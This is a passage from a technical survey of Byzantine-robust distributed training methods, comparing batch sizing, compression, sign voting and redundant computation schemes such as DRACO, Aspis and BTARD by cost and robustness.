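| 256 | 89.3% | 88.0% | 87.6% |
| 512 | 88.2% | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| 1,024 | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% |

The best batch size rose from 32 without attackers to 128 with one attacker and 256 with three. Even with momentum at β = 0.9, accuracy with the smallest batch fell by 29 percentage points under the stronger attack. A batch of 256 recovered most of that loss without extra gradient calculations, but using it as a precaution would lower accuracy by 2.8 points if nobody attacked.

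Larger batches also made training faster, because the workers exchanged gradients less often and used their GPUs more efficiently. In runs with centred clipping and no attackers, 160 passes took 2,007 seconds with a batch of 32 and 367 seconds with a batch of 256. The extra gradient work per step therefore doesn't have to lengthen a run.

Reducing noise doesn't help against every attack. Under another standard attack, which pushes the model against the honest gradient, Krum's accuracy was 10 per cent with batches of both 32 and 512, no better than guessing. The coordinate-wise median's accuracy fell from 84.0 per cent with the smaller batch to 79.2 per cent with the larger one.

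These batch sizes are hard to apply to language models. Each worker in the running example already averages over 100,000 tokens, and how much attackers can still interfere with training depends on how noisy the model's gradients remain after that averaging, which can't be determined from tests on CIFAR-10.

### Variance reduction

In variance reduction, a worker first calculates a full gradient over all its data. At each later step, it takes a small batch, calculates the batch's gradient at both the new and the old parameters, and adds the difference to the stored gradient. The two batch gradients use the same examples, so most of their noise cancels. Small errors still build up, so many versions recalculate the full gradient from time to time.

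Suppose a worker has 50,000 examples and uses batches of 50. An update takes 100 gradient calculations instead of 50, because the worker processes the batch twice. A full gradient every 1,000 steps adds an average of 50 per step. This triples the gradient work per step, so the method saves work only if it needs less than a third as many steps.

Full gradients are impractical for large language models. These models are usually trained on most of their text only about once, so computing a single full gradient would take as much computation as the whole training run.

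In theory, computing occasional full gradients can save enough steps to justify the extra computation. With ordinary noisy gradients and a non-convex loss, halving the length of the final gradient takes about sixteen times as many steps, and no method that uses only such gradients can improve on that rate under the standard assumptions. Byz-VR-MARINA, a robust method from 2023, achieves a better rate by occasionally computing full gradients. In practice, Yang and colleagues found it much less accurate than momentum when all workers drew from the same data.

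Some methods avoid computing full gradients. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* combines robust rules with a form of momentum that includes the two-gradient correction, and proves that this method converges at the optimal rate. The method still needs two gradient calculations per example. Liu, Li and colleagues propose a method that also compresses the gradients and works with batches of any size.

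### Fewer rounds through acceleration

When the gradients are nearly exact, the number of rounds depends mainly on the shape of the loss. The condition number of a convex loss is the ratio of its greatest curvature to its least. Ordinary gradient descent needs a number of rounds proportional to the condition number, because the steepest direction limits the step length, which makes progress along the flattest direction slow. Accelerated methods, which add part of the previous step to each new one, need a number of rounds roughly proportional to the square root of the condition number. For a condition number of 10,000, that could mean a hundred times fewer rounds.

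Shi and colleagues combine acceleration with large batches in a robust method. As the target error shrinks, the method's gradient work grows at the same rate as their lower bound. But acceleration reduces only the part of the work that doesn't depend on noise. When the target error is small enough that noise is the main difficulty, the κ term still accounts for most of the work.

Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) report in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that, because of a mistake, Shi and colleagues' original analysis of the aggregation error is valid only for a bounded condition number. They say a corrected analysis exists but was not yet public.

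Gaucher and colleagues treat the output of a robust rule as an inexact gradient, so they can use existing results about optimisation with errors. Their accelerated method reaches the same final error as ordinary robust gradient descent, apart from constant factors, but tolerates less disagreement among honest workers. The limit on κB² falls from 1 to about 1 over the square root of the condition number. For a condition number of 10,000 and κ = 1/3, B² would have to be below about 0.03 instead of 3. The reduction in communication is clearer than the reduction in computation, because the method requires two gradients per iteration and the analysis assumes that each honest worker calculates them over all its data.

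The other method uses a small trusted dataset on the server, or the data of one trusted worker. Between rounds, the server optimises an approximate loss based on this data and corrected with the workers' gradients. If each worker has m examples from the same source, the number of rounds can fall by a factor of up to about √m, or 100 for 10,000 examples. This method tolerates about as many Byzantine workers as ordinary gradient descent, but it requires trusted data and more computation on the server.

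Gaucher and colleagues tested both methods with logistic regression, a simple convex model, on handwritten digits. Ordinary robust gradient descent was much slower than either, and the accelerated method failed at a lower share of Byzantine workers than the other two. Shi and colleagues also used handwritten digits, with fourteen aggregation rules and nine attacks. They tested only the simplest of their three algorithms, because the two with the best guarantees are hard to tune. The simplest algorithm usually did best on a small neural network, but ordinary worker momentum was competitive.

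### A test on text

In *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026) used text rather than images, training a small GPT, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next character in Shakespeare. Each of the twenty workers, three of them Byzantine, had a different stretch of the text. The method combines worker momentum with nearest-neighbour mixing and a robust rule. The server then rescales the combined momentum to a fixed length before multiplying it by the learning rate, so an unusually large gradient can't cause an unusually large step.

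Under three attacks, training reduced the model's perplexity from over 60 to between 10.1 and 10.7. Perplexity is roughly the number of characters that are still plausible as the model's prediction. Robust training with ordinary momentum also worked, but rescaling gave the best or nearly the best result in most comparisons. In separate tests on handwritten digits, values of β from 0.9 to 0.99 consistently gave better results than lower ones.

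The model had about 400,000 parameters, 2,500 times fewer than the running example. Bolatov and colleagues compared robust methods with one another under attack, so their results show that momentum can work on text, but they don't show how many extra gradient calculations robustness required.

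## Network traffic and compressed gradients

Every robust rule described so far needs the workers' separate gradients, while plain averaging needs only their sum. Machines can add gradients together as they pass them along, so averaging puts far less traffic on the busiest network link.

### How all-reduce adds gradients in transit

A common form of all-reduce arranges the workers in a ring, and each worker sends data only to the next one. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning over Ring-All-Reduce Distributed Computing* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three workers and a three-parameter model.

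| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | 5 | 2 | −10 |
| Worker B | 8 | −4 | 7 |
| Worker C | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Sum | 22 | 1 | 5 |

To add up the third entry, C sends its 8 to A. A adds −10 and sends −2 to B, which adds 7 to get 5. The workers add up the other two entries at the same time, starting from different places in the ring. Each worker ends up with one finished sum, and the workers then pass the sums round the ring until each has all three.

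The workers can't find a median this way. B receives only the partial sum, −2, which could have come from 8 and −10 or from −1 and −1. With B's own 7, the median would be 7 in the first case and −1 in the second. They can't run Krum either, because it needs the distance between A's gradient and C's, and no worker on the ring has both.

With n workers, each worker splits its gradient into n parts and sends one part per step. Adding the parts takes n − 1 steps and sharing the results takes another n − 1, so each worker sends 2(n − 1)/n times the size of the gradient. In the running example, that is 38 steps of 0.2 GB, or 7.6 GB per worker. No form of all-reduce uses bandwidth more efficiently, according to a 2009 proof cited in *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020).

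A parameter server receives all twenty gradients, or 80 GB. Workers could instead send their whole gradients to one another, which *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes as a simple but inefficient form of all-reduce. Each worker would then receive nineteen gradients, or 76 GB, and could apply any robust rule itself.

| Method | Busiest link, 20 workers | Time at 100 gigabits per second | Busiest link, 200 workers |
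|---|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce | 7.6 GB | 0.6 seconds | 8.0 GB |
| Parameter server | 80 GB | 6.4 seconds | 800 GB |
| Full exchange | 76 GB | 6.1 seconds | 796 GB |

The parameter server's problem is that traffic is concentrated at one machine, which sends and receives a total of 160 GB per round. The twenty workers in a ring send almost as much in total, 152 GB, but that traffic is spread over twenty links.

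### Giving each worker one slice

Robust aggregation can spread its traffic in the same way. Each worker is responsible for one slice of the model, here 50 million parameters, and the other nineteen send it their values for that slice. It applies the robust rule to all twenty sets of values, including its own, and sends the result to the others. Each worker sends 3.8 GB in each of these two stages, or 7.6 GB in all, the same as in a ring. It needs to hold only 4 GB of values at once, compared with 80 GB for a central server.

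GPU software already uses this pattern for ordinary sums. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) calls it two-shot all-reduce. *LoCo* (2024), which proposes a way to train with low-precision messages, notes that the pattern's first stage can move about as much data as the adding stage of a ring.

The coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean give exactly the same result when each worker aggregates one slice of the gradients as when a single server aggregates the whole gradients. For rules that compare whole gradients, each worker calculates its slice's contribution to every distance between gradients, and the workers add up these contributions with a very small all-reduce.

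| Rule | What workers exchange besides the slices |
|---|---|
| Median, trimmed mean | Nothing |
| Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, nearest-neighbour mixing | 190 partial distances, once |
| Geometric median, centred clipping | 20 partial distances per pass |
| Iterative filtering | A 20-by-20 table of dot products |

Even the 190 distances take up less than a kilobyte per copy. Running the rule separately on each slice is simpler still, but the result may then combine different workers' gradients in different slices. The robustness coefficient κ doesn't get worse, because squared errors and variances both add up across slices. However, as with chunks, the stricter guarantee of strong rules such as RandEigen can loosen, here by a factor of √20, or about 4.5.

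Slicing is vulnerable because Byzantine workers also aggregate slices. If four of twenty workers were Byzantine, they could set 200 million parameters to any values, whatever rule the others used. Nine workers could aggregate each slice and vote on the result, but each worker would then receive about 34 GB in the first stage instead of 3.8 GB. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that keeps traffic close to that of all-reduce by having workers check one another's results. An operator that trusts some of its machines can instead assign the slices to those machines.

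### Three ways to compress a gradient

Workers can also reduce traffic by sparsification, which means sending only some of a gradient's d entries. Rand-k picks k entries at random and multiplies them by d/k to make up for the missing ones. With k = 1, the gradient (3, 1) becomes either (6, 0) or (0, 2), and the average of the two is (3, 1). Top-k sends the k largest entries instead, which usually works better in practice but isn't correct on average.

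Quantisation sends every entry with fewer bits. A worker might round 0.3 up to 1 with probability 0.3 and down to 0 otherwise, so the rounded value is right on average. Using one byte per entry instead of four reduces each gradient in the running example from 4 GB to 1 GB.

Error feedback makes up for what compression leaves out. If the gradient stays at (10, 4, 1), Top-1 sends the 10 in every round and the other two parameters never change. In a version of error feedback called EF21, the worker and the server both keep an estimate of the worker's gradient, and the worker sends only the largest entry of the difference between that estimate and the true gradient. It sends 10, then 4, then 1, and after three rounds the estimate is exact. The server must store an estimate for every worker, which takes 80 GB in the running example. SparseLoCo, the method Covenant-72B uses for compression, combines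 all three techniques.

### Why compression can defeat a robust rule

Compression conflicts with robustness when it makes honest workers send different values. Suppose twenty honest workers have the same gradient, and each sends a different random tenth of its entries, multiplied by ten to make up for the missing ones. For any one parameter, about two workers send a value and the other eighteen in effect send 0. If the server takes the median for each parameter, the result is 0 for almost all of them, and the model stops learning. Averaging would still work, because the scaled-up values are correct on average.

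When gradients are compressed, Krum selects a Byzantine worker that sends all zeros, because the zero gradient is closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other. The squared distance between two honest gradients after compression is about 18‖g‖², while the squared distance from each of them to the zero gradient is about 10‖g‖².

Keeping one entry in r at random adds a variance of (r − 1)‖g‖². For r = 10, this is 9‖g‖², so even a rule with the best possible κ for the running example, 1/3, can have a squared error of 3‖g‖².

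In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training*, Li, Allouah and colleagues (2026) reduce disagreement by having each worker calculate gradients on several parts of the data and send a compressed average. This also helps when the parts contain different kinds of data, a difference that other compressed methods can't correct for. But every worker needs a copy of the whole dataset, and the amount of gradient computation grows with the number of parts.

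### Byz-DASHA-PAGE, RoSDHB and Byz-DM21

Three recent algorithms avoid most of this extra noise without repeating gradient work on several machines. The earlier standard was Byz-DASHA-PAGE, from *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues, 2023). Each worker sends a compressed correction to the server's estimate of its gradient. The corrections shrink as training converges, so the compression noise shrinks too. Each worker also occasionally calculates a gradient over all its data. With the previous best method, Byz-VR-MARINA, workers occasionally had to send an uncompressed gradient, which Byz-DASHA-PAGE avoids. In tests with sixteen workers, three of them Byzantine, Byz-DASHA-PAGE also trained a simple classification model faster than Byz-VR-MARINA under four attacks.

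RoSDHB, from Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, has every worker send the same entries:

1. The server picks k parameters at random and tells every worker which ones.
2. Each worker sends its gradient's entries for those parameters.
3. The server multiplies them by d/k and updates a separate momentum for each worker.
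4. It applies a robust rule to the momenta and updates the model.

If honest workers have the same gradient, their compressed gradients are now also the same, so the median works again. The momentum gradually fills in the entries missing from any one round. Keeping the momentum on the server halves the workers' storage compared with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, from 16 GB to 8 GB in the running example.

With a shared choice of parameters, the workers also don't need to send the positions of their entries. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because workers that each choose at random could also avoid sending positions by generating their choices from a seed known to the server.

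*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) presents Byz-DM21, which uses Top-k with error feedback. Each worker calculates a momentum of its gradients and then a momentum of that momentum, which roughly halves the remaining noise when the averaging is strong. The worker then sends the largest entries of the difference between this double momentum and the server's estimate. Byz-DM21 never needs a full gradient or a large batch, so it is the easiest of the three to apply to large datasets. A faster variant, Byz-VR-DM21, calculates two gradients per example.

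The table compares the three when each worker in the running example sends a tenth of its entries. Methods that send the positions of those entries mark them with one bit per parameter, which takes 0.125 GB.

| Method | Sent per worker | Arriving at the server | Gradients the theory assumes | Error that more rounds can't remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 4 GB | 80 GB | – | κG²/(1 − κB²) |
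| Byz-DASHA-PAGE | 0.525 GB | 10.5 GB | Batches, with occasional full gradients | κG²/(1 − 2κB²) |
| RoSDHB | 0.4 GB | 8 GB | Full gradients | κG²/(1 − κB²) |
| Byz-DM21 | 0.525 GB | 10.5 GB | Batches | κG², assuming B = 0 |

The last column shows the final error without constant factors, assuming for the uncompressed method that momentum has removed the gradient noise. Compression adds little or nothing to this error, but training can take more rounds to reach it.

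### How much traffic compression really saves

For RoSDHB, the part of the error that shrinks during training is proportional to

r / (T(1 − κB²))

after T rounds. When workers send a tenth of their entries, r is 10, and the guarantee calls for ten times as many rounds. The total traffic is then the same as without compression, while the workers calculate ten times as many gradients.

Gupta and colleagues point out that compression and Byzantine workers worsen each other's effects in this formula, since r is divided by 1 − κB². But their proof requires κB² to be at most 1/7, so dividing by 1 − κB² adds at most 17 per cent. The proof also requires a learning rate more than 20,000 times smaller than ordinary gradient descent allows, so the formula shows how the number of rounds grows but can't be used to predict the number itself.

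Byz-DASHA-PAGE needs fewer extra rounds when Byzantine workers are rare. In the comparison by Gupta and colleagues, its number of rounds grows with

1 + 4(r − 1)(1/√n + √κ)

With four Byzantine workers out of 1,000, this is about 4.4 for r = 10, compared with 10 for RoSDHB. With four out of 20, it is about 30. These figures leave out constants that differ between the methods, so they don't show which is faster in practice.

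The bound for Byz-DM21 is more encouraging. When gradient noise limits progress, its main term doesn't depend on the amount of compression, so workers can send less without needing many more rounds. The same term is proportional to κ + 1 + 1/(n − f), so it hardly falls as honest workers join. Li and colleagues leave out the standalone 1 when they summarize the result, which makes adding workers seem to speed up training more than the theorem shows.

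RoSDHB performed better in experiments than in the worst-case theory. Gupta and colleagues trained with ten honest workers and up to nine Byzantine ones, using the trimmed mean. On handwritten digits, with workers sending at most a tenth of their entries, RoSDHB reached over 92.5 per cent accuracy and Byz-DASHA-PAGE about 88.5. On CIFAR-10 photographs, RoSDHB passed 70 per cent and Byz-DASHA-PAGE reached about 44. Sending fewer entries increased the number of rounds, but in some tests the smaller messages fully made up for the extra rounds.

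Neither CIFAR-10 result is close to what the same network can reach with full training. The runs lasted 300 rounds, or fewer than eight passes through the data with ten honest workers and batches of 128. The results show which method learns faster at first, but not how the final accuracies would compare.

Li and colleagues tested Byz-DM21 with twenty workers, eight of them Byzantine, on a9a, a small dataset for yes-or-no classification. Under four attacks, Byz-DM21 reached a lower loss than Byz-VR-MARINA and two other methods. It used Top-k while most of the others used Rand-k, so part of its advantage may come from the compression method. The comparison did not include RoSDHB or Byz-DASHA-PAGE.

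All three algorithms compress only what the workers send. The server still sends out the full 80 GB of parameters in every round. Rammal and colleagues propose another method, Byz-EF21-BC, that compresses both directions, but it needs full gradients in every round. The 8 GB that reaches the server with RoSDHB is still slightly more than a worker sends in ordinary uncompressed all-reduce.

### Voting with one bit per parameter

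Compression can improve robustness as well as reduce traffic when it limits what a worker can send. In sign-based majority voting, or signSGD, a worker sends only the sign of each gradient entry. For each parameter, the server returns the majority's sign, and every worker moves the parameter by a fixed amount in the opposite direction, to lower the loss. A worker that would otherwise send −54 million can only vote "minus", and its vote counts the same as any other.

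Messages shrink by a factor of 32 in both directions. In the running example, each worker sends and receives 0.125 GB, and the server handles 2.5 GB each way, which takes 0.2 seconds.

In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (2018), Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues proved that voting works with any share of Byzantine workers below half, provided those workers are "blind". A blind worker can flip, scale or randomise its own gradient, but must decide how before seeing it. This assumption fits many faults, but not attackers who know the true gradient and cooperate.

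When gradients are noisy, blind attackers do much less damage than attackers who know the true sign. If the true gradient for a parameter is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, an honest worker's sign is right about 54 per cent of the time. Blind attackers flip their own signs, so they vote correctly the 46 per cent of the time that those signs were wrong. With a fifth of the workers Byzantine, the expected share of correct votes is 0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.52, still a majority. Attackers who know the true sign always vote against it, so the share falls to 0.8 × 0.54 = 0.43 and the vote usually goes the wrong way.

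Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, extended the proof to such attackers. If p is the chance that an honest sign is right, the Byzantine share must be below

1 − 1/(2p)

| Chance that an honest sign is right | Byzantine share tolerated |
|---|---|
| 51 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 54 per cent | 7 per cent |
| 62.5 per cent | 20 per cent |
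| 75 per cent | 33 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 44 per cent |

Protection therefore weakens as training succeeds, because the gradients shrink while the noise remains. Worker momentum also helps here by reducing the noise. With β = 0.9 and a slowly changing gradient, it raises p in the example to about 67 per cent and the tolerated share to 25 per cent. Both proofs instead use batches to reduce the noise. They assume a batch size equal to the number of training steps, which would be far too large for most long runs.

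They also assume that the noise is symmetric with a single peak. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a gradient entry that is 50 a tenth of the time and −1 the rest of the time. Its average is 4.1, but nine votes in ten are negative, so adding honest workers only makes the wrong result more certain. The same happens when a few workers hold data that the others lack, because the majority outvotes them however large their gradients are. Bernstein and colleagues checked the noise for three parameters of an image classifier and found it close to symmetric, but all the workers in that kind of test draw from the same data.

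They also trained ResNet-50, a larger image classifier, on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, using 7 to 15 cloud machines. Voting took about 25 per cent less time than all-reduce for the same number of passes through the data, with slightly lower accuracy. Communication was often four times faster, rather than the ideal 32 times, partly because compressing the signs takes time. With voting, a language model completed each pass about three times faster than with Adam, a standard training method, but learned less per pass, so the two methods were about equal after two hours.

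The image classifier still learned when three of seven machines sent inverted signs, but it needed a lower learning rate to train smoothly. In a smaller test, Multi-Krum was set to tolerate two attackers and failed completely when there were more, while voting lost accuracy gradually.

### Voting without a server

A vote can run on a ring, unlike a median of full-precision values, because the number of positive votes is a sum. Fang and colleagues use this in an algorithm called BRACE. By their formula, each worker in the running example would send 3.9 GB, about half as much as in ordinary all-reduce. Most of that traffic comes from using 32 bits for every partial count. Using five bits, which is enough for a count from 0 to 20, would reduce the traffic to about 0.7 GB.

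Fang and colleagues tested BRACE with 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, its error rate was 24 per cent without an attack and between 24 and 26 per cent under eight attacks, while the error rate of ordinary all-reduce reached 89 per cent under one of them. BRACE failed when 45 per cent of the workers were malicious. It also did better than an ordinary majority vote, which Fang and colleagues credit to a threshold that requires stronger agreement. As written, however, the threshold applies only to positive results. With their threshold of 5, a vote of 52 to 48 for "plus" produces "minus", because the margin is only 4.

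BRACE assumes that malicious workers falsify their gradients but pass on the partial counts correctly. A worker that can send anything could replace the counts and so decide the vote for every parameter. With slicing, each worker counts the votes for one slice, so a dishonest worker can falsify the results for only a twentieth of the model. Slicing also takes less traffic than the ring, about 0.24 GB per worker, because the workers send single votes instead of partial counts.

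## Repeating or checking the workers' computation

Every method described so far compares gradients that workers calculated from different examples. Such gradients differ even when every worker is honest, so an attacker can pass off a false gradient as normal variation. If two workers use the same examples, their gradients should be identical, and a mismatch proves that one of them is wrong. Repeating every calculation can remove the attackers' influence completely, but it multiplies the work. Repeating a few calculations chosen at random adds much less work but leaves attackers some time to do damage.

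### Exact recovery with DRACO

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) adapted the majority vote of state machine replication to gradients. In the simplest version, the server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1. All the workers in a group calculate the same gradients, and each worker sends the sum of those gradients to the server. The server accepts the sum sent by the majority in each group, then adds the accepted sums together. Training then proceeds exactly as it would without attackers.

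For f = 4, each group has nine workers. Twenty workers can't be divided evenly into groups of nine, but 18 workers form two groups. Each worker then processes half of the batch instead of an eighteenth, which is nine times as much work.

A cyclic version works with all twenty workers. It arranges the twenty shares of the batch in a circle and gives each worker nine consecutive shares, so worker 1 has shares 1 to 9, worker 2 has shares 2 to 10, and so on. Each worker sends one weighted sum of its gradients, with weights taken from an error-correcting code, like those phones use to repair garbled messages. To find the bad workers, the server multiplies every message by the same random vector, which reduces each message to a single number. It then solves a small system of equations to locate up to four errors, and recovers the total from the remaining messages.

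In both versions, each worker sends only one message the length of a gradient, and the server's computing time is O(nd). Nearly all the extra work is computing gradients, which takes 13.5 seconds per round in the running example instead of 1.5. Chen and colleagues proved that no scheme of this kind can recover the exact total with fewer than 2f + 1 copies, however the workers encode their messages.

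In return, there is no loss of accuracy. Unusual examples keep their full influence, because the vote compares only copies of the same calculation.

Chen and colleagues timed the scheme by training the image classifier ResNet-152 on 45 cloud machines without GPUs, five of which were Byzantine. The table gives seconds per step.

| Method | Gradient calculation | Communication | Encoding and aggregation | Total |
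|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1.6 | 28.0 | 0.1 | 29.7 |
| DRACO, groups | 20.8 | 39.4 | 8.0 | 68.2 |
| DRACO, cyclic | 23.1 | 39.4 | 12.6 | 75.0 |
| Geometric median | 1.7 | 39.7 | 212.3 | 253.8 |

With groups, the gradient calculation took 13 times as long but the whole step only 2.3 times as long, because a slow network accounted for most of the time. Transfers also dominate the running example if the baseline is a parameter server, where they take 12.8 of the 14.3 seconds per round. DRACO lengthens that round to 26.3 seconds. This is more than twelve times as long as a round with all-reduce, which takes only about 2.1 seconds.

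The timing comparison with the geometric median is weak evidence about median rules in general. One pass over 45 gradients of this size takes roughly ten billion operations, which a 16-core server should finish in about a second, so 212 seconds suggests either hundreds of passes or slow code. The accuracy results are more informative. On CIFAR-10 photographs with a smaller network, DRACO reached 90 per cent accuracy and the geometric median never did.

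### Fewer copies and a robust rule

The 2f + 1 bound applies only to exact recovery. DETOX, a 2019 successor to DRACO by some of the same researchers, needs fewer copies because it allows an approximate result. Small groups of workers vote on their gradients, as in DRACO, and the server then applies a robust rule to the winning gradients (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, *ByzShield*, 2020).

Suppose 15 workers form five groups of three, and four of the workers are Byzantine. Two attackers in the same group win its vote. If the attackers are assigned to groups at random, they control 15 per cent of the groups on average, compared with 27 per cent of the gradients without repetition. But if they can choose their groups, they can form two pairs and control two of the five groups, or 40 per cent, so repetition makes the attack stronger.

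An operator can prevent this by reshuffling the groups every round, if the same machines stay Byzantine throughout. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy assume a more powerful attacker, who knows every assignment and can corrupt a different set of machines each round. They also note that DETOX's theoretical guarantees require fewer than one worker in 40 to be Byzantine, so tolerating four would take more than 160 workers.

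Their own scheme, ByzShield, makes it harder for attackers to hold most copies of the same piece of the batch. For 15 workers, the server divides the batch into 25 pieces in a five-by-five grid. It then uses three Latin squares, which are grids where each of five symbols appears once in every row and once in every column. Each of the 15 symbols is assigned to one worker, who processes the five pieces in the cells where that symbol appears. Each piece has three copies, and any two workers share at most one piece, so two attackers can corrupt at most one of the 25 pieces. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy checked every possible choice of four workers and found that four attackers can corrupt at most five pieces, or 20 per cent.

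*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) proposes Aspis, which also tries to identify the attackers. Aspis assigns one piece to every possible trio of workers, which makes 455 pieces for 15 workers. Each worker processes 91 pieces and shares 13 of them with each other worker. The server links two workers if they agree on all 13. Honest workers always agree, so they are all linked to one another. The server looks for the largest set of workers who are all linked to one another and treats everyone outside it as Byzantine. Finding this set can be very slow in general, but it took at most 15 milliseconds in tests with 100 workers.

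Attackers who falsify everything are easy to find this way, because they disagree with all the honest workers. The server then loses only the four pieces that it gave to attackers alone, or 0.9 per cent of the total. Attackers who cooperate can avoid detection by disagreeing with only four of the honest workers and agreeing with the other seven. The server then finds two sets of eleven workers in which everyone agrees. One contains the honest workers, and the other contains the attackers and the seven honest workers they agree with. Since the server can't tell which set contains the attackers, it takes a vote on each piece and applies a median to the winning results. The attackers can win at most 28 of the 455 votes.

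| Scheme, for 15 workers and 4 Byzantine | Copies of each gradient | Gradients each worker sends | Largest share corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust rule alone | 1 | 1 | 27 per cent |
| DETOX | 3 | 1 | 40 per cent |
| ByzShield | 3 | 5 | 20 per cent |
| Aspis | 3 | 91 | 6 per cent |
| DRACO, cyclic | 9 | 1 | 0 per cent |

The extra protection in ByzShield and Aspis requires more network traffic, because the server needs a separate gradient for every piece. For a model with a billion parameters, ByzShield's 15 workers would send 300 GB per round, which takes 24 seconds at 100 gigabits per second. With Aspis they would send almost 5.5 TB, which takes more than seven minutes. Konstantinidis and colleagues recommend Aspis mostly for fairly compact models.

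Aspis also needs large batches, since each of the 455 pieces must contain at least one example. In most tests the other methods used 480 examples per batch, while Aspis used between 1,365 and 14,560 for the same number of workers. Konstantinidis and colleagues blame these large batches for Aspis's weaker results against simple attacks.

Aspis+, a variant designed for such attacks, uses only 35 pieces for 15 workers. Every pair of workers shares exactly one piece, and the server reshuffles the assignment in every round. The server records disagreements and stops using any worker that has disagreed with more than f others. In experiments where the same randomly chosen machines stayed Byzantine for 50 rounds, Aspis+ identified all of them within about five rounds. Having the same machines stay Byzantine is closer to the situation in a data centre, where the same defective chip keeps producing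 errors.

### Accuracy and training time

These schemes improved accuracy most against subtle attacks. Konstantinidis and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 15 workers, two or four of which used the *A Little Is Enough* attack. Aspis's final accuracy was, on average, at least 35 percentage points higher than that of the median or DETOX. Against a cruder attack that reversed the gradients, most methods reached about 80 per cent accuracy, which left little room for improvement. The comparison did not include worker momentum, a defence that requires much less computation.

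Using 25 workers, Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy measured training times of 3.14 hours for the plain median, 4 hours for DETOX and 10.81 hours for ByzShield, with DETOX and ByzShield computing each gradient five times. Workers in these two schemes process the same number of examples, so ByzShield's extra time comes mainly from sending and combining more gradients. DETOX did five times as much gradient work as the plain median but took only 27 per cent longer, which again suggests that calculating gradients was a small part of the total time. Aspis, with only three copies of each gradient, took up to five times as long as other schemes to make the same number of passes through the data.

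On fast GPUs connected by a fast network, calculating gradients takes up a larger share of each round, so calculating each one three times would nearly triple the round's length. By comparison, the best possible defence without repetition needs about 1.8 times as many steps in the running example.

### Spot checks in BTARD

Correcting a wrong gradient by vote takes a majority, but a single honest recalculation is enough to expose it. Gorbunov and colleagues use this in Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce (BTARD), which needs no trusted server. Each step has five stages:

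1. A public random seed determines which examples each worker must use. The worker calculates its gradient, cuts it into n slices and publishes a hash of each. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes.
2. Each worker combines everyone's values for one slice by centred clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to the others.
3. The workers draw a random number together. Each publishes the hash of a secret random string and reveals the string only after all the hashes are out. The combined strings give a number that nobody could predict.
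4. This number selects one or more validators and the same number of workers to check. A validator skips its own next gradient, recalculates the selected worker's last one and compares the hashes.
5. If the hashes differ, the validator accuses the worker. Everyone else repeats the calculation, and they ban whichever of the two was wrong.

A worker has to commit to a gradient before it learns whether the gradient will be checked. Byzantine workers could try to waste time with false accusations, but any worker that makes one is banned.

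The workers must also check the clipping, since a Byzantine worker could return a false result for its slice. When the clipping is correct, the shortened differences between the result and the workers' values add up to zero. To test this, the workers draw a random direction and each publishes the component of its own shortened difference along it. These numbers must also add up to zero. Other Byzantine workers can hide a false result by publishing false numbers, but they then risk exposure when a validator recalculates their gradients.

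Some offences, such as sending one worker the wrong data, leave no public evidence. The victim can have the offender removed without proof, but only by leaving the run as well. In the running example, if a Byzantine worker abuses this rule to remove an honest one, three attackers remain among 18 workers, and their share falls from 20 to 17 per cent.

The checking adds little traffic. Each worker transfers on the order of d + n² data. The d term is the gradient slices, which take up 7.6 GB in the running example, as in all-reduce. The n² term consists of hashes and single numbers. With 20 workers, a set of 400 hashes of 32 bytes takes up 13 KB, so even several sets are negligible. But with 10,000 workers, each set would take up 3.2 GB, and the method would need changes.

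### How long an attacker can cheat

With 16 workers and one check per step, a worker that cheats has a 1 in 16 chance of being checked. If it is the only Byzantine worker, any validator that checks it will expose it. If there are seven Byzantine workers, it also escapes when the validator is one of the other six, who make up six of the 15 possible validators. The chance of exposure per step is then 1/16 × 9/15, or 3.75 per cent.

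| Steps with a false gradient | Chance of escape, 1 Byzantine worker | Chance of escape, 7 Byzantine workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94 per cent | 96 per cent |
| 10 | 52 per cent | 68 per cent |
| 50 | 4 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 100 | 0.2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 150 | 0.006 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

Spot checks alone would be a poor defence, because a worker can ruin the model with one enormous gradient and will probably not be caught. Centred clipping limits the damage from each false gradient, and the checks limit how many an attacker can send. Spreading them out doesn't let an attacker send more, because the chance of being caught depends on how many it sends.

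BTARD's checks change how the extra work grows as the target error ε shrinks. For convex losses, attackers add a term to the bound on the number of steps. In the bound by Alistarh and colleagues, this term is α²/ε², where α is the Byzantine share. In BTARD's bound, it is proportional to n²α/(mε), where n is the number of workers and m is the number of checks per step. This doesn't contradict the lower bound by Alistarh and colleagues, which covers servers that can only examine the gradients they receive. With 20 workers, four attackers and one check per step, and ignoring constants, BTARD's term is smaller only for target errors below 0.0005, which take long runs to reach. At ε = 0.01, it is twenty times larger.

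### Tests with BTARD

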